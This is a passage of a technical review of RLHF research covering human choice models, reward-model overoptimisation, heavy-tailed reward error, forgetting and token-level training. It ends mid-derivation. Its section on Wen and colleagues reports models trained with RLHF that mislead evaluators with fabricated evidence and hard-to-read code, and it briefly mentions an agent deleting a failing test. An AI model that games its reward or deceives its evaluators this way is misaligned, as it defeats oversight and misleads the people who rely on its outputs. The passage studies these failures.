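In most preference data nobody knows the true reward, so it is hard to say which model of choice fits best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* avoids this problem by teaching people the reward. Participants learned a game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After playing, they compared pairs of short clips of the van's movements. The final dataset contains 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

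The researchers could then calculate how well each model predicted these choices. They fitted a scale for the rewards on part of the data and measured the average loss on the rest:

| Model of choice | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always predicts 50–50 | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

People's choices depended on where the van ended up as well as on what it had earned. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, participants still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position. Regret, unlike summed reward, takes that position into account.

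Both models still leave much uncertainty about what people will choose. The regret model's loss of 0.57 corresponds to a typical probability of about 57% for the actual choice, compared with 54% for summed reward. Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, because participants could answer "same", and no prediction can achieve a loss below 0.69 on those answers. The study removed people who understood the game poorly or preferred hitting a sheep, which probably helped the regret model, since it assumes that people can recognise good decisions.

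The effect of the preference model on the learned policy depended on the amount of data. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one, although the regret model's policy usually performed slightly better. A measurably wrong likelihood can therefore still produce a good policy.

However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those comparisons, the model produced a policy worse than choosing moves at random. The harm from the wrong model of choice thus depended heavily on which clips people compared, and the loss figures alone would not have shown this.

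Wu deliberately swapped 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF before training a small reward model. Random swaps changed about 20% of the model's choices on test pairs, while swaps on the pairs with the smallest reward gaps changed 40%. Human data can show how often labels are unreliable and where a choice model fits badly, but the damage to a trained policy also depends on which comparisons are affected and how the policy uses the reward.

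The delivery game is also a long way from ordinary RLHF, where both models make the same predictions about complete responses to one prompt.

### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

Wen and colleagues tested trained policies directly on people, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program. The team trained models with about 7 billion parameters using PPO, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training without telling them which were which.

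For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements. The last column below gives the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

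| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

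Correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which uses the experiment as a case study, reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward model. In the reading task, the evaluators were only slightly better than chance before the model was trained with the task-specific reward, and worse than chance afterwards.

The evaluators were not simply trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on both versions of the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained reading model's arguments were more consistent, and its fabricated evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model's code was harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, which made the models more accurate and their wrong answers far less likely to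 mislead people.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the original code and found that it cut the reading passages to a few hundred tokens. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check whether the argument was true.

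They reran the reading task with the general reward model. With roughly the original settings, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original paper. They then switched to Llama 3.1, which is newer and can take in longer texts, gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again left out the text that had been missing, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but not why accuracy originally fell as the reward rose.

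According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team considered the limited information part of the design, because human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full passage. Evaluators with partial information are realistic, but a laboratory would not normally hide the passage from the model that has to answer the question, and the original paper does not mention hiding it. The programming task has a milder version of the problem, since about a third of the prompts were cut short. Its reward also came from two easy tests chosen to imitate human checking, not from a model trained on human labels.

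*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which RLHF raised both evaluators' satisfaction and the frequency of misleading language, such as unverified claims. This is not a replication, because satisfaction ratings don't measure how often evaluators accept a wrong answer as correct.

Wen and colleagues' human results still show that optimising against a reward that cannot check the facts can produce errors that people in a hurry accept. They are much weaker evidence about how often RLHF has this effect when the policy and the reward model are given the relevant text. Chandna and colleagues' repaired model was more accurate but still got 28% of the questions wrong. They did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether people would find those mistakes more or less convincing than the ones the model made before training.

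## Experiments that measure the KL penalty against a known true reward

Wen and colleagues asked people to judge a model's outputs from before and after training. Two measurements can show that something went wrong, but finding when further optimisation starts to do harm takes many measurements in every run, and human labels for all of them would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by treating the scores of one large reward model as the true reward.

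### A reward model in place of people

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" reward. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both its proxy and gold scores. Only the proxy score influenced the policy, so a widening gap between the two shows that the policy is exploiting the proxy's errors.

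Gao and colleagues optimised the proxy score with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy gave the highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it gave the highest score, 0.90, to an answer about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34.

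### Where the true reward peaks

Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. With d = √KL, the formulas that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

R is the gain in gold score, measured in standard deviations of that score. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to each experiment, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

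Gao and colleagues have no derivation of these formulas, but they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The other formula cannot be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where its derivative, α − β·log d − β, is zero. This gives d* = exp(α/β − 1) and a gain of β·d*. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, chosen for illustration, the curve runs as follows:

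| KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 49 | 7.0 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

At 148 nats the policy is no better than when it started, although its proxy score would still be rising. The peak is fairly flat, so stopping anywhere between 9 and 49 nats would give at least 86% of the best possible gain. However, the peak's position is very sensitive to the constants: lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves it from 20 nats to 106.

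Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α for reinforcement learning was nearly the same at every size. The policy can therefore be optimised further against a larger proxy before the gold score starts to fall. More comparisons also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of all sizes were barely better than chance, and making four training passes over the same comparisons made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

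Random error in the proxy cannot explain the downturn. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then the expected gold score for a given proxy score is

E[gold ∣ proxy] = proxy · Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) )

with all averages set to zero. If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped being useful.

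Fresh labels should help with this. If a laboratory retrains the proxy on them k times at equal intervals of d, the fitted curve predicts an extra gain of β·d·log k. In the example above, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 10 from 0.79 to 6.3. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

### The penalty as early stopping

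In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty. The penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point the gold score was the same as in a run with no penalty. They compare the penalty's effect to early stopping.

At a given distance from the reference, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold reward. The higher proxy score is expected, because π* has the highest proxy reward of all policies at its distance. If this holds generally, choosing the penalty's weight amounts to choosing the distance at which to stop, and the KL controller that Ziegler and colleagues used sets that distance more directly.

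The finding comes with a warning that it may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits each update, which slowed the growth of the KL divergence even in the runs without a penalty. The experiment therefore compared PPO's update limit alone with the same limit plus a KL penalty.

KL distance is also a poor way to compare different methods. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score. A limit of 10 nats is therefore near the end of the range for best-of-n but may come early in a PPO run.

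### When the reward error has a heavy tail

Early stopping works only if a small KL divergence implies little exploitation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this implication sometimes fails. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

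If the proxy reward of the reference policy's responses is heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε above zero there is a policy with an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. The proof constructs one. Pick a high threshold t, and raise the probability of responses with rewards above t to c/t. These responses contribute at least c to the average, however high t is. If F(t) was their probability under the reference policy, the KL divergence is roughly

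(c/t) · log( (c/t) / F(t) )

The logarithm is the price of making a rare event common, and c/t is how often the policy pays it. With a heavy tail, −log F(t) grows more slowly than t, so the product goes to zero as t rises. With an exponential tail it levels off instead. For c = 10:

| Probability of exceeding t | t | New probability | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
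| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 |

Suppose the heavy tail comes from the error and the true reward has a light tail. Since the KL divergence is close to zero, the average true reward can hardly have changed. The policy has achieved an arbitrarily large gain in average proxy reward by very rarely giving a response that the proxy vastly overrates. The χ² penalty would be far larger than the KL penalty, since the χ² divergence in the first row is about 100,000.

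A heavy tail also makes the formula for π* invalid, because Z, the average of exp(U/β) over the reference policy's responses, is infinite for every β. The objective therefore has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find the policies in their proof, which are one family among many with high proxy reward. The policy it finds depends on the training dynamics.

If the error X and the true reward V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. This is because the factor exp((V + X)/β) in π* splits into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so with independent error the optimal policy raises the true reward by exactly as much as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β. The only harm from the error is a larger KL divergence.

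It matters a great deal whether the error is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, so the proxy looks unbiased. But very high proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with a large error, and selecting for them brings the average true reward back to 0.

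### The tails of actual reward models

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts were approximately normal, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

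Random sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but Llama would almost never write it, as its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward, which is a very poor use of the KL budget.

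These measurements are of the reward, and a light-tailed reward is only indirect evidence of a light-tailed error. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Still, heavy tails seem unlikely to explain the downturn that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the error in those experiments depended on the true reward, so that responses with large errors also tended to be bad. They add that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

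### Overoptimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation also occurs with DPO, which never queries a reward model on new responses. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC, and tried seven KL weights for each method. In place of a gold reward, they used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to those in the dataset.

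For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Runs with a weak KL constraint often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter models got worse almost from the start, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly overoptimised. IPO also kept the policy closer to the reference at the same KL weight, as it was designed to do.

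No training statistic reliably predicted the decline in win rate. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at predicting the preferred summary was almost unrelated to its win rate. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove the decline, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues had fitted to best-of-n, did about as well as the reinforcement-learning curve. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in Gao's formula.

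### A larger gold model and more comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, re-examined the effect of data size, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean pattern. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000.

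Their theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws is about σ·√(2·log m) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so if all of these are possible answers to the prompt, the data limit the gain to roughly σ·√(2·log 2M). A policy K nats from the reference can gain at most σ·√(2K), the same relationship as for the optimal policies with normal rewards. The two limits are equal when K = log 2M, so the useful distance grows with log M, and ten times as many comparisons increase it by about 2.3 nats.

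In the experiments, the highest gold score reached with each proxy grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M. Increasing M from 3,000 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only a quarter. The pattern held when Bradley–Terry noise reversed about a third of the labels.

A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the square-root form is hard to confirm for the smallest proxy, though the evidence for it was stronger with the larger ones. More importantly, Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies. They sampled 8,192 responses per prompt, then either picked the best of N or reweighted the responses using the formula for π*. Picking the best of 8,192 gives a policy only about 8 nats from the reference policy. Their results therefore describe the optimum of the objective at modest distances and do not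 show what PPO does at 50 or 100 nats.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

A KL penalty may also help a model keep the skills it already has. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They used either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty. As the model improved at the new task, its old skills declined under supervised fine-tuning but stayed almost unchanged under GRPO.

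They looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods, using a small network so that they could repeat the training many times. The network first learned to recognise digits and items of clothing. It then learned a task in which any even digit was a correct label for an image of an even digit, and likewise for odd digits, so many different policies could get the task entirely right. The loss of accuracy on clothing depended closely on KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained model, and the divergence is measured only on inputs from the new task. A quadratic fit gave R² = 0.96.

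This often-quoted figure is for the small network. For the language models, R² was 0.71. The figure also uses forward KL, whereas the usual RLHF penalty is reverse KL. This made little difference in the small network, where reverse KL had an R² of 0.93. Measures of weight change had much lower R² values, from 0.34 to 0.58.

Shenfeld and colleagues then asked why reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model without a penalty. On the science task, they compared two on-policy methods, which learn from responses generated by the current policy, with two that learn from a fixed set of other responses. One method of each kind also learned from wrong answers. The on-policy methods moved less from the starting model for the same accuracy, whether or not they used wrong answers.

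They also prove that, under some regularity conditions, policy-gradient training with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the always-successful policy closest to the starting one. This is the filtered reference policy that Dymetman derived as the limit when the KL penalty shrinks to zero. In the proof, they treat training as repeatedly keeping only the policy's successful outputs and fitting the policy to them.

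Small gradient steps give a somewhat different result from the theorem. Suppose a policy has one logit for each of three responses. Two are correct, with starting probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and the third is wrong. The closest policy with 99% accuracy keeps the 4:1 ratio and is 0.64 nats from the starting policy. Gradient ascent on the expected reward favours the more common answer and reaches 99% with probabilities of about 0.96 and 0.03, which is 0.76 nats away. Supervised training on the rarer answer alone would end up 2.3 nats away. On-policy training therefore stays close to the starting policy here, but it loses more variety than the theorem implies, as in the runs where GX-Chen and colleagues' model settled on one of two right answers.

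Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, made a similar comparison with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the improvement on the trained task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points:

| Model | Trained task | Supervised: gain, drop | GRPO: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | following instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | general knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 |
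| Llama 3.1 8B | arithmetic puzzles | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | following instructions | 24.2, 5.6 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | general knowledge | 9.4, 14.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | arithmetic puzzles | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty (β = 0 instead of 0.05) made little difference to this trade-off, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is the main reason for the smaller losses. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers came much closer to GRPO when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

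The two teams disagree about the role of KL. Chen and colleagues report that the link between distance and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. They attribute the difference to the direction of the divergence, an explanation Lambert also presents in his textbook. In their simulation, when a policy has separate peaks for old and new knowledge, training with reverse KL can move the new peak without disturbing the old one. With a single peak, the result reversed, and forward KL caused less forgetting.

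One of Chen and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of *RL's Razor*. Correct answers sampled from the starting model are samples from the filtered reference policy, which is the closest policy to the starting model that always succeeds. Supervised training on them should therefore cause little forgetting, but in their experiments it caused a lot. The trained model may have ended up far from the distribution of its training data, particularly since matching GRPO's gains required a high learning rate. Shenfeld and colleagues' rule could still hold, because it concerns how far the model actually moves, but choosing a nearby target is evidently not enough to prevent forgetting.

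This work does not show that on-policy training makes the KL penalty unnecessary in RLHF. Gao and colleagues' PPO runs were also on-policy, and without a penalty they moved far enough from the initial policy to reduce the gold score. The difference is probably due to the reward. Once every response to a prompt scores 1, the advantages are all zero and that prompt no longer changes the policy. With a learned reward, a higher score is nearly always possible, so the policy keeps changing.

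### What a synthetic true reward leaves out

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward model gives each response a single score, and the preference labels follow from these scores without error. The preferences therefore contain no cycles, no conflicting tastes between groups and no evaluator oversights. Overoptimisation can also come from a gap between the labels and what people actually want. The experiments cannot detect this second source, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work.

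The riddle illustrates the problem. Out of 30,000 responses, the proxy scored a sentence about a pothole highest. The gold reward model gave that sentence 0.55 and the standard answer, "A sponge", 0.48, so the policy had improved by the experiment's definition.

Gold and proxy models may also share errors, since both were GPT-3 models with the same kind of pretraining in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If both overrate confident answers, a policy that becomes more confident raises both scores, and this looks like real progress in the results. The gold model is also less reliable on text far from its own training data, which is where the curves turn down. Shared errors would make the true peak come earlier than the measured one, but errors in the gold model alone could make it earlier or later.

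### Whether verifiable rewards are safer

A verifiable reward, such as a check of the final answer, has no tail to exploit because it cannot exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic case. They also warn that imposing a limit can distort the goal. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

If an imperfect check accepts every correct answer, the formula for π* guarantees that lowering β never reduces the optimal policy's accuracy, because every answer that passes gets the same reward. Suppose the reference policy answers correctly with probability a, gives a wrong answer that passes with probability f, and otherwise fails. As β falls, the optimal policy's accuracy rises from a towards a/(a + f). With a = 0.2 and f = 0.05, it rises from 20% towards 80%. A learned reward can give different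 scores to answers that would all pass the check, and at small β the policy concentrates on whichever response the reward model overrates most.

This guarantee has limits. Accuracy can fall if the check rejects correct answers in an unfamiliar format. For example, if half the reference policy's answers are correct but only a tenth of those pass, and 10% of all its answers are wrong but pass, accuracy drops from 50% towards 33%. A wrong answer that passes may also be worse than one that fails, as with the agent that deletes a failing test. The guarantee also covers only the exact optimum for each prompt. A trained network can learn a trick on problems it cannot solve and then use it on problems it could have solved.

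The forgetting experiments provide little evidence on this, because both teams measured success on the new task with the same kind of check that supplied the reward. The closest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues' programming task, where the reward for passing two easy tests was bounded and automatic but still left plenty of room for the model to learn the wrong thing. To measure how common this is, researchers would need to use the gold-reward design with a weak check as the proxy and a much stricter one as the true reward, and track both throughout training.

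## Experiments on whether the sequential structure matters

The average gradient is the same whether a response is treated as one action or as one action per token, provided that the model writes all the text, the reward arrives at the end and γ = 1. An experiment can therefore find a difference only if it also changes something else, usually the discount, the critic or the point at which the reward arrives. Papers often present such experiments as tests of "token-level" against "bandit" training, so readers have to check what each one varied.

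### Discounting

The oldest of these comparisons is now mainly of historical interest. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to continue film reviews for 48 tokens. A classifier scored how positive the text was. They simulated a bandit by setting γ to 1 and compared it with lower discounts, using PPO and their own variant, NLPO, which stops the model from choosing unlikely tokens. Perplexity measures how surprising GPT-2 finds the text, so a high value suggests unnatural writing. The figures are averages over five random seeds:

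| Algorithm | γ | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 0.489 | 32.4 |
| PPO | 0.5 | 0.511 | 35.9 |
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.605 | 33.5 |
| PPO | 1 | 0.651 | 41.0 |
| NLPO | 0.5 | 0.490 | 37.3 |
| NLPO | 0.95 | 0.637 | 32.7 |
| NLPO | 1 | 0.624 | 43.7 |

At γ = 1, sentiment was about as good as at γ = 0.95, but the text was much less natural. Ramamurthy and colleagues concluded that a token-level formulation with discounting is at least sometimes better.

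But the discount changes the objective. At γ = 0.95, the final score is discounted to 9% of its value at the first of 48 tokens, while the KL penalty for that token counts in full. Relative to the reward, the penalty on the first token is about 11 times as strong as at γ = 1, which would tend to keep the text natural. I doubt this explains everything, because PPO with a discount but no KL penalty reached a sentiment of 0.838 at a perplexity of 41.9. The γ = 1 runs lost about as much naturalness but reached a much lower sentiment, so they also seem to have trained badly.

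Later practice went the other way, and Lambert finds γ = 1 even in implementations that treat each token as an action.

### Whether the critic helps

The critic is the part of PPO that uses the sequential structure. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that RLHF does not need the critic. Only complete responses are rewarded, so they preferred to treat the whole response as one action. They also expected less noise than in games or robotics, because a fine-tuned model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step.

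Ahmadian et al. (2024) trained Llama and Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. Plain policy-gradient training beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the model and dataset. The leave-one-out version, RLOO, also beat DPO and a method that fine-tunes on the best of several samples.

These comparisons changed several parts of PPO at once, but another of their experiments isolates the critic. PPO usually estimates an advantage by adding up its one-step estimates, δₜ, with decreasing weights:

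Âₜ = δₜ + λ·δₜ₊₁ + λ²·δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, the estimate relies on the critic's value for the next state. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final score minus V(sₜ). In the toy problem, suppose again that the critic values the state after v at 0.5 instead of 1.5. The average advantage estimate for v is then −0.1 + λ, which is −0.1 at λ = 0, 0.4 at λ = 0.5, 0.85 at λ = 0.95 and the correct 0.9 at λ = 1.

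Ahmadian and colleagues tried these four values of λ with a Llama 7B model, and the reward was higher the closer λ was to 1. They also found that PPO clipped its loss less than 5% of the time on average, and that turning clipping off made no meaningful difference.

All four λ runs treated tokens as actions, and the best one still subtracted the critic's estimate for each partial text. The result is therefore evidence against trusting the critic's predictions, not against the token-level reading.

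Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view of the critic in work on mathematics but proposed the opposite remedy. In *VinePPO*, they found that PPO's critic was barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps in a solution, so they replaced it with sampling. A program can return to any point in a response by feeding the partial text back to the model, which is impossible in most physical environments. VinePPO does this at each reasoning step, samples K continuations and uses the share that reach the right answer as the value estimate V(s).

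The estimate is unbiased for any K but can be noisy. If the true chance of success is 50%, nine continuations give an estimate with a standard error of about 17 percentage points, so a step that improves the chance by 5 points would be hard to detect from one response. To save computation, VinePPO gives all the tokens in a reasoning step the same advantage.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and the easier GSM8K, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO, and it matched the baselines' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Time is the fairest measure here because every method trained on 64 responses per question, but VinePPO also generated the extra continuations.

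The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If the critic is poor, both dropping it and replacing it with a better estimator can improve results. How much a better estimate helps may also depend on the task. In one VinePPO example, a single step determines whether the solution will be correct, and most steps in the data hardly change the chance of success. By contrast, the score for a chat answer may depend a little on many parts of the text.

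More recent results suggest that an ordinary critic makes little difference on easy problems. In *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025), PPO scored 81.9% on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and GRPO, which has no critic, scored 82.4%. With Qwen3-8B the scores were 91.8% and 92.1%. Researchers are still working on critics, however. VAPO, a 2025 method, pretrains the value model and adapts the advantage estimate to the length of the response.

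### Rewards for single tokens

Another way to use the sequence is to give rewards before the end. In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) first train a model with DPO and then use its token log-ratios as rewards in PPO. They add the score from a small reward model after the last token. They call the method reinforced token optimisation (RTO).

With Llama-3-8B, RTO scored 27.0 on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length, compared with 19.5 for ordinary PPO. On Arena-Hard, with a correction for style, RTO scored 20.3 and PPO scored 16.2. A language model judges the answers in both benchmarks. RTO used a different reward from PPO and also gave rewards more often, so this comparison does not show which of the two differences mattered.

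A further experiment separates them by moving the same rewards to different places:

| When the token rewards arrive | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| After each token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| At the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| After the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| After each token, with their total subtracted at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |

A given response receives the same total reward in each of the first three rows, so the objective is the same. In the last row, the DPO model no longer affects the total, which is just the ordinary reward model's score, and the method still does about as well as in the first row. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the token rewards help mainly through reward shaping, which means changing when rewards arrive without changing their total.

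The toy problem shows how shaping can help. At β = 1, the tokens of response C have log-ratios of 0.72 for v and 1.05 for c. With shaping, the reward is 0.72 for v and 3 + 1.05 − 1.77 = 2.28 for c, so the total is still 3. If an untrained critic values every state at zero, the one-step advantage of v is 0 with the ordinary reward and 0.72 with the shaped one. At λ = 1, the return from v would be 3 in both cases. Shaping therefore gives early tokens credit that they would not get from a poor critic. Like the VinePPO result, this is evidence that PPO's usual estimates of token value could be improved.

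The paper also offers a theorem in favour of the token-level reading. With a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of length H, a learner that sees only the total score may have to try all Aᴴ responses to find the best one. A learner that sees a reward for each token needs at most A^(ξ+1) tries, where ξ is small if the policy that defines the rewards strongly favours some response. With A = 10, H = 5 and ξ = 1, the maximum falls from 100,000 tries to 100. Because the second learner receives more information, the theorem shows that detailed feedback is valuable, but not that it helps to treat one score per response as a token-level problem.

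Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, took the token-level formulation further. Their algorithm, KLQ, has no separate objective for the policy. It writes the value of a token as

Q(s, a) = β · log( π(a ∣ s)/π_ref(a ∣ s) ) + V(s)

and trains this quantity to predict the return, which changes the policy's probabilities at the same time. They prove that its updates match those of a modified version of PPO.

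With Pythia-1B, KLQ and PPO achieved similar rewards on summarisation and dialogue. GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's answers at every penalty weight tested, but it judged only 32 prompts per dataset. If the two methods were equally good, a win rate on 32 independent prompts would have a standard error of about 9 points. Both algorithms treat tokens as actions, so the experiment doesn't test whether that is useful. Early tests suggested that KLQ benefits from relying partly on its own value estimates, unlike PPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments.

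### Is GRPO just filtered fine-tuning?

Samineni and colleagues make the strongest case that the sequential description adds nothing. They point out that the state in the token-level MDP only records past actions, and that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. They argue that these two features reduce the problem to a contextual bandit and GRPO to filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning, in which a model repeatedly generates answers, a checker marks them and the model trains on the marked answers.

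Their derivation starts from the GRPO objective, drops the KL penalty and assumes that no probability ratio reaches its clipping limit. With a reward of 1 or 0, all correct answers to a prompt have the same positive advantage, and all wrong answers have the same negative advantage. The objective reduces to a weighted sum that raises the log-probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones. The fine-tuning method they compare with GRPO uses fixed weights of 0.5 for correct answers and −0.5 for wrong ones.

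The algebra is sound, but the comparison method is hardly ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It samples from the current model, uses GRPO's ratios and clipping, and pushes down wrong answers. Let p be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. For fresh samples, the identity behind the policy gradient gives

E[ 1{correct} · ∇log π(y) ] = ∇p

E[ 1{wrong} · ∇log π(y) ] = ∇(1 − p) = −∇p

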